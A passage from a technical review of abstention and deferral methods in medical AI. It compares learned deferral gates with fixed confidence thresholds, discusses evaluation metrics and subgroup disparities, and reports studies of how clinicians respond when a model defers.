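| Bayesian network | Disagreement among ten draws from a learned range of weights | 39.0% | 95.8% |
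| One-stage gate | Extra "defer" output | 64.3% | 85.0% |
| Two-stage gate | Small network that reads an ensemble's outputs | 44.2% | 98.1% |

Wundram and Baumgartner then raised the deferral rate and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the last two columns, on the remaining photographs. This average gives the rare glaucoma cases as much weight as the healthy ones, and it should rise if a method defers its likely mistakes.

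Softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network did better the more they deferred. Both learned gates deferred the right photographs at first, but one began to do worse at a deferral rate of around 15% and the other at around 40%. Monte Carlo dropout did worse the more it deferred, so even a widely used uncertainty score can be a poor basis for a threshold.

The two-stage gate mostly deferred photographs with glaucoma, whether or not the model had diagnosed them correctly. Wundram and Baumgartner call this an unwanted shortcut. It is a poor way to find errors, but balanced accuracy may exaggerate the harm to patients. Suppose a model detects 150 of 300 glaucoma cases, then defers 200 of the 300, including 140 that it had detected. It detects 10 of the 100 that remain. Its detection rate falls from 50% to 10%, but the number of patients it wrongly clears also falls, from 150 to 90. In a screening programme,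 the 140 detected cases that it deferred would have gone to a specialist anyway.

The uncertainty scores were also hard to use. Most photographs had scores near zero, and a small change in the cut-off could make a system defer everything. For the Bayesian network, useful cut-offs differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Such a number would mean little to a hospital committee, as would R-GCRED's cut-off on variance.

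Wundram and Baumgartner needed only one trained model to try 200 cut-offs, but to change the deferral rate of a learned gate, they had to train it again with a different deferral cost. They trained ten versions of each gate, and small changes in the cost led to large changes in the rate. Few of the versions deferred a high share of photographs, so there is the least data on the gates at high deferral rates.

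### No data on the clinician

The main argument for learning to defer is that a gate can compare the model with the clinician. Wundram and Baumgartner gave their gates no data about a clinician, so they could not test this argument.

The two-stage gate uses the loss of Mozannar and Sontag with one change. The original loss rewards deferral only for patients whom the clinician diagnosed correctly. Here the reward is a constant, $\beta$, for every patient:

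$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \beta \log p_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

Let $q_k$ again be the share of patients with data $x$ who have diagnosis $k$. The average loss is lowest when

$$p_k = \frac{q_k}{1+\beta}, \qquad p_{\text{defer}} = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta},$$

so the ideal gate defers when the largest $q_k$ is below $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.8, it defers whenever the likelier diagnosis has less than an 80% chance of being right. This is Chow's rule. Training a gate with this loss is therefore an indirect way to reach a fixed threshold on the model's confidence, and even a perfect gate could not have treated patients A and B from the earlier example correctly.

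The one-stage gate also learned from only a preset cost. The study therefore gives developers good reason not to train a gate when they can supply only a cost. It does not show whether a gate trained on clinicians' successes and failures would have beaten SWAG on the same photographs. Wundram and Baumgartner list as limitations that they tested only two learned methods and used only one dataset.

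### A better gate or a better classifier

Another problem with these comparisons is that training a gate also changes the classifier. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, argue that leading learned methods did well because their training produced more accurate classifiers, not because their gates chose cases better. In one comparison where the classifiers answered for every image, an ordinary classifier was right on 85.68% of them, and those trained with a gate or an abstention option were right on 86.23% to 86.51%.

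On 1,000 images, the ordinary classifier would make about 143 errors and the best of the others about 135. Suppose each defers 200 images that contain 60% of its errors. That leaves about 57 errors for the first and 54 for the second. The second looks better at abstaining, although both deferred the same share of their errors.

Feng and colleagues recommend training the network with the gate, then discarding the gate and applying a threshold to the classifier's confidence. A developer who follows this advice uses a learned method during training and a fixed threshold with patients. However, their evidence does not come from clinical data.

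The benefit to the classifier may not be dependable either. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* tested the idea with *SelectiveNet*, the network with a separate output for accepting cases. On one dataset, the 2024 benchmark gives these error rates at 90% coverage, each uncertain by about half a percentage point:

- An ordinary classifier with a threshold on its confidence: 6.4%.
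- SelectiveNet with its own gate: 7.1%.
- SelectiveNet with a confidence threshold in place of its gate: 6.8%.

Replacing the gate seems to have helped slightly, as Feng and colleagues would expect, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty. The ordinary classifier had the lowest error of the three, so there is no sign here that training with a gate improved the classifier.

The same problem makes it hard to interpret the learned gates' decline on the glaucoma photographs. Each deferral rate came from a separately trained network. If accuracy fell between 15% and 30% deferral, the gate may have chosen worse cases to defer, or the network at 30% may have been a worse classifier.

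### Twenty datasets with the predictor held fixed

Researchers can remove this confound by training one model, recording its predictions, and applying each abstention rule to them. The model's errors are then the same for every rule, so any difference in the results must come from which cases each rule selects.

Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, compared a fixed rule with a learned gate for models that predict a quantity instead of a diagnosis. One task was to estimate the age of a child's skeleton from an X-ray of the hand. The model gives a best estimate and an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The fixed rule was to abstain when the interval is wide, while the gate was trained together with the model.

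The gate did better on all 20 datasets, on both the typical size of the errors and the interval score. This score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the interval misses the true value, and lower is better. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which it misses.

A rule that rejects wide intervals can drop a good prediction and keep a bad one. For example, the interval for one child's X-ray is 30 months wide and contains the true age, so it scores 30. The interval for another child's X-ray is only 12 months wide, but it misses the true age by two months. The miss adds a penalty of 80, giving a worse score of 92.

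In the real data, when each rule accepted about 70% of cases, a median of 5.4% of the intervals accepted by the gate missed the true value, compared with 11.3% for the width threshold. The gate accepted slightly wider intervals, by a median of 9.3%, but reduced the penalty for misses by 71%. Wide intervals miss less often, so a rule that rejects them discards many that contain the true value.

The gate also beat a rule based on disagreement among five separately trained models. Disagreement was usually worse than width at finding errors, but it worked best for Doku on film ratings, so no score is best for every task.

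#### How far the result reaches

Holding the predictor fixed compares only the gate and the width rule. The comparison may have favoured the gate, because the predictor had learned alongside it and concentrated on the cases it would accept. A hospital would also want to know which complete system is better. Rubi and Katz compared their whole system with a separately trained interval model and a width threshold, and their system did better on 16 datasets and worse on three. On one of those three, which involved predicting the decay of a ship component, the separate model had less than half the error when both systems accepted 70% of cases.

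A hospital also cannot assume that it would get the same benefit by adding a gate to software it already owns. If diagnostic software is locked, the gate can only be trained after the model is finished. When Rubi and Katz trained a gate this way for a frozen interval model, the median error was 5.6% higher than with joint training, and the result was worse on 15 of the 18 tabular datasets.

Very little of the evidence is clinical. The collection includes wine quality, taxi journeys, diamond prices and the apparent age of celebrities. Only the skeletal age task uses medical images, and its test set has just 200. A gate meant to accept 90% of these images accepted 68%, and one meant to accept 30% accepted none. Rubi and Katz treat the skeletal age dataset as illustrative.

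Their models also don't make diagnoses. A gate might help with confident wrong diagnoses too, because they resemble narrow intervals that miss the true value, but Rubi and Katz leave classification to future work.

### How a summary number can mislead

Researchers often compare abstention rules by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all coverage levels. A smaller area is supposed to mean a better system. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors.

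Suppose two systems each make two errors on the same 20 patients. When each system's predictions are sorted from most to least confident, system A's errors rank 1st and 20th, and system B's rank 10th and 11th.

| Patients accepted | System A: errors (selective risk) | System B: errors (selective risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| 10 | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| 15 | 1 (7%) | 2 (13%) |
| 20 | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |

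A hospital that wants to accept 15 patients should choose system A, which makes half as many errors as system B at that coverage, even though B has the better AURC (0.072, against 0.182 for A). A's AURC is high because the first patient it accepts is an error, so its error rate is 100% when it accepts one patient, 50% when it accepts two and 33% when it accepts three, but no hospital would buy a system to accept so few patients.

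Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all patients instead of by accepted patients. They call the result the generalised risk:

$$\text{Generalised risk} = \frac{\text{wrong predictions among accepted cases}}{\text{all cases}}.$$

Its average over all levels of coverage is the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. Both systems in the example have an AUGRC of 0.0525, so averaged over the possible cut-offs, about 5% of all patients receive a wrong prediction that the system accepted. An error in first place counts 1.8 times as much as one in tenth place, instead of almost five times as much.

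AURC gives extra weight to confident errors because it divides by a small number of accepted cases. A hospital might want a measure that penalizes these errors severely, since a threshold can't stop them, but the extra weight has nothing to do with how much an error harms the patient. If some errors are more harmful, developers can give them a higher loss directly, which AUGRC allows.

Whether a learned method appears better can also depend on the measure. On a set of everyday images, Traub and colleagues compared a learned abstention score with one based on Monte Carlo dropout. The learned method had the more accurate classifier and ranked its errors better, yet dropout had the better AURC. Only four of the learned method's 446 errors caused the first four peaks in its risk curve. Both methods made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Medical datasets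 can have the same problem when the reference diagnosis is one doctor's opinion. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets.

AUGRC does not remove the confound that Feng and colleagues describe, however. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy and $r$ the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one. Traub and colleagues show that

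$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-r)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

When accuracy $a$ and ranking quality $r$ are both 0.80, AUGRC is 0.052. If $a$ rises to 0.85 and $r$ stays the same, AUGRC falls to about 0.037. A reader who saw only the two AUGRC values might credit the abstention rule with an improvement that came entirely from the classifier. Researchers comparing abstention rules should therefore use the same classifier throughout or report $a$ and $r$ separately.

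Rubi and Katz summarised their results with AURC, but started the curve at 30% acceptance, which leaves out the part where a single error has the most effect. Their finding on missed intervals doesn't depend on AURC.

### Noisy images, new hospitals and a new camera

A gate learns from examples of past failures, so a change in the images could easily make it unreliable. Wundram and Baumgartner tested this by adding five levels of blur and five of random noise to the glaucoma photographs. Blur made little difference to most methods. With moderate noise, the two-stage gate consistently deferred photographs that the model had diagnosed correctly. The one-stage gate became so erratic that lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes made it defer less.

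But most of the fixed thresholds also failed under noise. Only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked as expected, and the Bayesian network's scores were still too small for a practical cut-off. SWAG samples its networks from around the path that training took, and Rabanser reports good results from a related method, which compares a model's predictions at different stages of training. Both methods produce a score without training the network when to defer, so it can't learn a shortcut such as deferring every patient with glaucoma.

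Artificial noise is a limited substitute for a real change of equipment, so Wundram and Baumgartner also tried photographs from a type of camera absent from the original dataset.

| Method | Glaucoma detected, new camera | Healthy eyes cleared, new camera |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.2% | 84.6% |
| Ensemble | 4.2% | 97.4% |
| SWAG | 70.8% | 21.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 29.2% | 81.2% |
| Bayesian network | 16.7% | 91.5% |
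| One-stage gate | 58.3% | 51.3% |
| Two-stage gate | 0.0% | 99.1% |

None of the models was usable, so the researchers did not test deferral. A model that misses almost every case of glaucoma makes too few correct predictions about the disease for any deferral rule to keep. The useful response would have been to stop using the system on any photographs from the new camera, as a check for unfamiliar inputs might do.

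Traub and colleagues ran another test on medical data, using images of tissue slides. The shifted slides come from hospitals that were not in the training data. The table gives AUGRC as a percentage, and lower is better.

| Score | Familiar slides | Shifted slides |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.8% | 9.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| DeepGamblers, which learns when to abstain | 0.3% | 12.4% |
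| ConfidNet, which learns to estimate confidence | 0.4% | 8.6% |

DeepGamblers went from best to worst of the four, as critics of learned gates would predict. But ConfidNet, which is also learned, beat the model's own confidence on both sets of slides. AUGRC combines accuracy with ranking, so the figures don't separate the effect of worse diagnoses from the effect of worse abstention in each increase.

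Rubi and Katz found that their gate responded to unusual cases better than a threshold did. In each tabular dataset, they identified the variable most closely related to the model's errors and selected the 20% of cases with the highest values. The gate's abstention rate was a median of 19 percentage points higher among these cases, compared with 5 points for the width threshold. This is weaker evidence about a new hospital than the tissue slides are, because the cases came from the same source as the training data and were chosen because the model was already known to do badly on such values.

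### When each method wins, and the missing clinical test

A learned gate is most useful when the obvious score can't detect the errors that matter, as when interval width could not detect missed values. In the comparison by Rubi and Katz, the gate helped most on tasks where the model's errors varied widely in size and where interval width tracked that variation. On the task of estimating people's ages from photographs, the gate lowered the interval score only from 52.99 to 51.95, although a perfect choice of cases would have lowered it to 38.20.

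A fixed threshold is the better choice when the developer has a score that ranks errors well but no data on the clinician. It also suits a clinic that needs to change its deferral rate often. The choice of score deserves as much attention as the choice between fixed and learned thresholds. On the glaucoma photographs, SWAG worked and Monte Carlo dropout did not, though both used the same kind of threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods in retinal disease screening, addresses the choice of score.

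The evidence doesn't clearly favour either method when patients come from a new hospital or images come from a new camera. Learned gates and several thresholds failed badly in some tests, but one learned score did best on slides that differed from the training data.

None of these studies uses the same diagnostic model to compare a good fixed threshold with a gate that has learned from real clinicians. Such a test would need a locked model, clinicians' independent readings of every case, and diagnoses confirmed by a method such as biopsy. Researchers could then apply a confidence threshold, a deferral band like CoDoC's and a gate that sees the image, and compare the team error when each method defers the same number of patients. They would also need to repeat the test at a hospital whose data they had not used for tuning.

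The mammography data used for CoDoC include readings and biopsy results from several centres. A group with access to the original images could train a gate on them and simulate most of this comparison without recruiting new patients.

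## Whether abstention protects patients with rare conditions and from minority groups

Selective risk, team error and the area under a risk–coverage curve are all averages over patients, so a system can improve on all three while its accepted predictions get worse for the patients who are hardest to diagnose, if those patients are few.

### A better average and a worse group

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 patients have a common condition and 50 have a rare one. The model was trained on few examples of the rare condition and often misclassifies it as the common one with high confidence.

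| Confidence required | Common cases accepted | Of these, right | Rare cases accepted | Of these, right | Accuracy among all accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 950 | 855 (90%) | 50 | 25 (50%) | 88.0% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 665 (95%) | 30 | 9 (30%) | 92.3% |
| 0.95 | 480 | 470 (98%) | 20 | 2 (10%) | 94.4% |

Raising the cut-off to 0.95 lowers the error rate from 12% to 5.6%, but the system is wrong about 18 of the 20 rare cases it accepts. That is fewer than the 25 it misdiagnosed without abstaining, but more than the 12 or 13 expected from deferring half of all patients at random. Abstention also creates a new risk for those 18 patients, because a clinician who knows that accepted predictions are 94% accurate has less reason to question their diagnoses.

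The average selective risk $R$ weights each group's error rate $R_g$ by the group's share $w_g$ of the accepted cases:

$$R = \sum_g w_g R_g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R_g \le \frac{R}{w_g}.$$

The 20 rare cases in the last row make up 4% of accepted cases. The system could misdiagnose all of them and still meet a guarantee that at most 6% of accepted predictions are wrong. Whenever a group's share of accepted cases is smaller than the error limit, controlling the average error rate does not limit the error rate within that group. This applies to any cut-off chosen to control average risk, and more calibration data only makes the estimate of the average more precise.

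Conformal prediction gives each patient a list of possible diagnoses and aims for the list to contain the true one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that, on real hospital records from MIMIC-IV, the standard method met its overall target but fell short for several clinically important groups.

### Confident mistakes in the worst group

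The concern goes back to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, in which Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets where a model can learn a misleading shortcut. The tasks were to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, tell waterbirds from landbirds, detect toxic comments, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and find pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest X-rays.

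Doctors often treat pleural effusion with a chest drain, so a model may learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no drain, and these patients may not have been diagnosed or treated.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. In the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention, the results were much less encouraging:

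- On the celebrity photographs, accuracy fell.
- On the birds, comments and X-rays, accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- On the sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% at 50% coverage, but the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew.

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the model's confidence if its prediction is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. Confidence is 0 when the model is completely unsure. A cut-off of $\tau$ removes every case with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of a group's margins at or below $\tau$, the accuracy among its accepted cases is

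$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}.$$

For symmetric, bell-shaped margins, this accuracy rises with the cut-off if the group starts above 50% and falls if it starts below. For example, if two groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1 and −0.25, raising the cut-off from 0 to 1 and then 2 increases the first group's accuracy from 84% to 96% and then 99%, but reduces the second group's from 40% to 32% and then 23%.

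A group whose accuracy starts above 50% can still fall further behind. The researchers measured this by comparing each model with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but chooses them at random, without regard to group. In the last row of the table above, this comparison model would be about 70% accurate on the rare cases it accepted, compared with 10% for the real system. The models the researchers tested also did worse than their comparison models on the worst-performing group.

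Jones and colleagues show that this is hard to avoid. They prove that if the worst group has an error rate of 40% and everyone else has one of 10%, a model can match the comparison model at every cut-off only if borderline cases are at least four times as common in the worst group. Their simulations rarely met this condition.

Only one of the five datasets is medical, and according to Stanford AI Lab, the researchers selected its X-rays to strengthen the link between drains and effusion. The study is therefore good evidence that abstention can widen gaps, but it doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals. Later work has mostly extended the argument. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) says that abstention can amplify disparities where uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that researchers usually check fairness only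 for broad groups, which can hide differences between smaller ones.

### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested abstention on hospital data in which no shortcut had been deliberately strengthened. The data were intensive-care records and chest X-rays from a single US hospital, and the models predicted which of 25 conditions each patient had. One model used the records, another the X-rays, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) used both. The models abstained when their predicted probability was too close to 50%.

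The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient with the condition than to one without it. They calculated it for all patients and for the accepted patients over a range of cut-offs. For all five models, AUROC was lower on average among the accepted patients, although it should have been higher if abstention removed the right cases. The AUROC of MedFuse, the most accurate model, fell from 0.739 to 0.705.

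MedFuse's results for individual conditions varied widely:

| Condition | Patients affected | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, averaged over cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 45% | 0.718 | 0.755 |
| Congestive heart failure | 31% | 0.792 | 0.842 |
| Shock | 18% | 0.820 | 0.748 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 0.855 | 0.676 |
| Conduction disorders of the heart | 11% | 0.824 | 0.826 |
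| Acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke | 8% | 0.856 | 0.560 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 7% | 0.665 | 0.606 |

Abstention lowered the score for 15 of the 25 conditions, each of which affected fewer than 23% of patients. It raised the score for the other ten, nine of which affected more than 23%. The exception was conduction disorders, which the X-ray model could detect well without the records. But the averages over cut-offs are imprecise, and the one for stroke is uncertain by about 0.18 in either direction.

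Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to poor calibration. They report that the models often assigned low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to wrong ones, particularly for under-represented conditions. MedFuse's calibration error for gastrointestinal bleeding was about one percentage point across all patients, but about 90 points among the patients who were bleeding. In all three combined models, conditions with a larger calibration error among the patients who had them tended to have a lower AUROC after abstention.

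However, a perfectly calibrated model can produce the same pattern. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 patients have a condition. The model gives 900 patients a 3% risk, and 27 of them have it. It gives the other 100 a 53% risk, and 53 of them have it. If the model abstains when its confidence is below 95%, it accepts only the 900 patients and predicts that none of them has the condition. It is right for 97% of them but wrong for all 27 who have the condition. Among all 80 patients with the condition, the calibration error is 64 percentage points, because this measure groups patients by a diagnosis that nobody knows when the model makes its prediction.

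AUROC is also a harsh test of abstention for a rare condition, because most of the accepted patients have similar, very low risks that are hard to rank. The researchers also note that AUROC collapses at extreme cut-offs. The fall for stroke therefore probably overstates the harm. The 27 cleared patients are still a problem, and helping them would take cut-offs based on losses rather than better calibration. With the losses from the earlier screening example, the system would clear only patients with a risk of 2.5% or less, so it would defer all 900. A hospital would have to decide whether finding the 27 patients is worth 900 reviews.

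The researchers also tried giving rare conditions more weight in training. This raised MedFuse's average AUROC after abstention from 0.705 to 0.764, although the gains varied by condition and were rarely statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 100, the squared error of the predicted probabilities fell from 49.6 to 21.5 among patients who had the condition, but rose from 6.3 to 19.5 among those who did not.

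### Missed abnormalities in endoscopy

High accuracy among accepted cases can hide missed disease even when the disease is common. Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, trained five networks on 837 images of the digestive tract, all of one size, to find abnormalities. To imitate a change of equipment, they tested the networks on 5,909 images of other sizes. The system averaged the five networks' probabilities and abstained when the result was too uncertain.

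| | All images | Most confident 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 5,909 | 1,477 |
| Accuracy | 0.683 | 0.852 |
| Specificity | 0.845 | 0.985 |
| Sensitivity | 0.461 | 0.611 |

Abstention almost eliminated false alarms among the accepted images, but the system still missed 39% of the abnormal ones. It labelled about three-quarters of the accepted images, or roughly 1,140, "normal". The published rates imply that about 200 of these were abnormal, so a clinic that skipped expert review of confident normals would be wrong about 18% of them. This casts doubt on Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues' conclusion that abstention "reliably triages confident-normal cases".

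Deferral helped somewhat. The 4,432 deferred images included about 85% of the abnormalities that the model had missed, while random deferral would be expected to include 75%. Uncertainty was highest for images of mild ulcerative colitis, a subtle inflammation that even experts grade inconsistently, so the system tended to defer them to a person.

The model was less uncertain, on average, about the test's only 78 images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, than about images of polyps. But the researchers describe detection of Barrett's as variable and detection of polyps as high. A confidence cut-off may therefore accept predictions about a rare finding that should be deferred.

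Recalibrating the model's probabilities on some of the new images reduced the calibration error from 0.172 to 0.036 but did not change how the images ranked by uncertainty, so at 25% coverage the system would miss the same abnormalities. The system did much better when the researchers split the images at random, so that the test images resembled those used for training. The most confident quarter then had no errors.

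### Separate cut-offs for separate groups

A hospital could set a separate cut-off for each group, using calibration data from that group's patients. This gives each group its own guarantee but reduces coverage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested the idea on science questions grouped by difficulty. Separate cut-offs reduced violations of the risk limit from 9–11% to zero, but the share of questions the model answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single cut-off.

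Small groups may not have enough calibration patients. Under the conformal rule described earlier, a 1% limit on wrongly cleared patients requires at least 99 patients from the group, even if the system makes no mistakes on them.

Using a different cut-off for each group also requires knowing which group a patient belongs to. The patient's age and the camera that took the photograph are usually recorded, but a system for detecting past strokes can't apply a special cut-off to stroke patients, because they haven't been identified yet. Developers can instead set a special cut-off for the prediction "no stroke". They would look at the risks that the model gave to past stroke patients and set the cut-off low enough that very few of those patients would have fallen below it.

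Separate cut-offs also can't fix a bad ranking. In the invented example, raising the cut-off for rare cases lowers accuracy, so the only safe choice would be to defer the whole group. Those patients would all have to wait for a clinician, a drawback that Jones and colleagues left to future work.

A hospital also cannot detect the problem by checking whether its system defers cases from each group equally often. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal coverage at every cut-off only if the confidence score is independent of group, and notes that equal coverage does not mean equal accuracy. At the 0.95 cut-off in the invented example, coverage is 51% for common cases and 40% for rare ones. An auditor who saw only these figures might think that the higher deferral rate was protecting the rare cases.

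### Groups that nobody has labelled

Fixed thresholds are easier than learned ones to adapt to known groups, because adding a cut-off requires no retraining. But the number of cut-offs grows quickly when groups overlap, as with older women photographed on a particular camera, and each combination has fewer patients for calibrating its cut-off.

A learned gate can take such combinations into account without a separate cut-off for each. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a gate that sends each image either to a clinician or to one of several models, each trained for a particular group. In its analysis, the gap between groups narrows as the gate gets closer to choosing the best reader for each image. But a group that makes up 5% of patients has little effect on average error, so a gate trained to minimise that error may learn little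 about the group, and it may rely on a shortcut, as the two-stage glaucoma gate did. Developers would have to add a group constraint to the training and then check that it worked.

Jones and colleagues had more success changing the model than the abstention rule. They used group DRO, which trains the model to minimise error in the worst-performing group. Accuracy was then similar across groups before any abstention, and abstention improved accuracy in the worst group at close to the rate of the group-blind comparison. Small gaps remained on the bird and chest X-ray datasets. The method needs group labels during training but not in use, so a hospital could combine it with a single fixed threshold.

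Developers often don't have labels for characteristics such as sex or ethnicity, so *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction* groups patients by patterns in the model's uncertainty instead. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses algorithms to search medical images for groups on which a model does badly, and finds much larger gaps in performance between these groups than between recorded demographic groups. For example, a check by age, sex and ethnicity would not pick out patients with fluid but no chest drain.

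There is less direct evidence about ethnic minorities. The X-ray, intensive-care and endoscopy results compare patients by chest drain, condition and finding, so they don't show whether abstention works equally well across ethnic groups.

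## How clinicians handle the cases a system defers

Patients from every group still need a diagnosis after the system has deferred them, and the clinician who makes it can be wrong. Team error therefore has two parts:

$$\text{Team error} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk} + (1 - \text{coverage}) \times \text{clinicians' error on deferred cases}.$$

Suppose a system accepts 70% of patients, is wrong about 4% of them, and defers the rest to clinicians. The system's mistakes affect 2.8% of all patients. If clinicians are wrong about 15% of the deferred patients, their mistakes affect another 4.5% of all patients, and the team's error rate is 7.3%. But the system deferred these patients because they looked hard to diagnose, so clinicians may be wrong about more of them. If clinicians are wrong about 25%, the team's error rate is 10.3%.

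Whether a team error of 10.3% is acceptable depends on how often the model would have been wrong about the deferred patients. If it would have been wrong about 24% of them, using the model for every patient would have lowered the overall error to 10% and taken no clinician time.

Researchers usually estimate clinicians' error on deferred cases from old records. Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, studied chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. Physicians alone were 80.8% accurate and the AI alone 84.7%. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI read first and deferred to a physician if it was uncertain. The AI could decide up to 79% of cases this way. With the AI deciding 79%, the gain over the AI alone would disappear if physicians were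 about ten percentage points less accurate on the deferred X-rays than the records suggest.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, cite this work as one of several simulations that assume clinicians treat a deferred case as if no AI were involved, and they tested that assumption. The simulated team results for CoDoC also depend on it.

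### "The model defers to you"

The participants were 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. They decided how to treat acute respiratory failure in written cases based on 45 real patients. The three common causes of the condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these or none, so each case requires three diagnostic decisions, one for each cause. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the true diagnoses.

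Every clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the remaining six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the AI's score for all three conditions, from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely). The other 134 saw the same display with some scores withheld and the message "the model defers to you" in their place. Before they could continue, these 134 had to confirm that a deferral meant the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

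No gate chose which scores to withhold. The researchers used the true diagnoses to select 28 of the 135 predictions, about 11% of them correct and the rest wrong. So the study tests how clinicians respond to deferral, not whether a threshold or a learned gate can find the right cases to defer. These are the results for the 28 predictions:

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
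| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who were treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who were not treated for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The fall in accuracy when clinicians saw the mostly wrong scores is automation bias. Withholding the scores almost restored diagnostic accuracy and returned unneeded treatments to their previous level, but it did not reduce missed treatments. When a patient with pneumonia had a wrongly low AI score, clinicians were about as likely to leave the pneumonia untreated after reading the deferral message as after seeing the score. They seem to have taken "the model defers to you" to mean something close to "pneumonia is unlikely".

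The statistics are a little weaker than they look in the table. The preregistered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, and the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% without AI to 46% with deferral was not statistically significant. The rise in missed treatments was significant, but the fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have played a part, although it is hard to see why it would increase missed treatments without changing unneeded ones.

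Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read the deferral as the absence of a diagnosis, despite the check at the start. Or they may have shown availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may think more about heart failure.

Experience with decision-support software may matter more than medical training when an AI defers. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, missed treatments were 13 points higher when the AI deferred than when there was no AI. The difference was 2 points among those who had used one. Physicians were less misled by wrong scores than nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but missed treatments rose by 10 or 11 points in both groups when the AI deferred. The study was too small to test these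 differences formally, and the clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more often physicians.

These results don't make withholding a bad idea. Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, which were 91% accurate. On these, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group with deferral. Weighted by the number of predictions, treatment accuracy over all 135 was about 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with deferral. A real gate would improve accuracy less, because it would have to select which predictions to withhold without the true diagnoses. The average improved because there were fewer unneeded treatments, which would offer little reassurance to a hospital that worries mainly about untreated patients.

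### When the deferral message helps

An earlier experiment on a simpler task had a better result. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The model had deferred all 80 photographs, but the researchers didn't tell participants that it had deferred every one. Each person saw 20 photographs with no information from the model, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both.

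Participants were right about 58.4% of the photographs shown with no message and 61.9% of those shown with only the deferral message. Across all the photographs, showing participants the prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

The harm came from photographs the model got wrong. On those, participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while a correct one raised it by 5.1. Bondi and colleagues attribute this difference to how often people already agreed with the model. Without seeing its prediction, participants gave the same answer as the model on 69.6% of the photographs it classified correctly and 44.9% of those it got wrong, so there were fewer answers for a correct prediction to change.

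People do not reliably disregard an uncertain prediction, which bears on the suggestion by Kompa and colleagues that it could still appear on the clinician's screen. *Automation bias in medicine* describes the same effect in physicians. Their accuracy fell when they saw an incorrect automated diagnosis, and it fell more among less expert physicians. Physicians' confidence also became a poorer guide to whether they were right, so a doctor misled by an incorrect diagnosis may not feel unsure.

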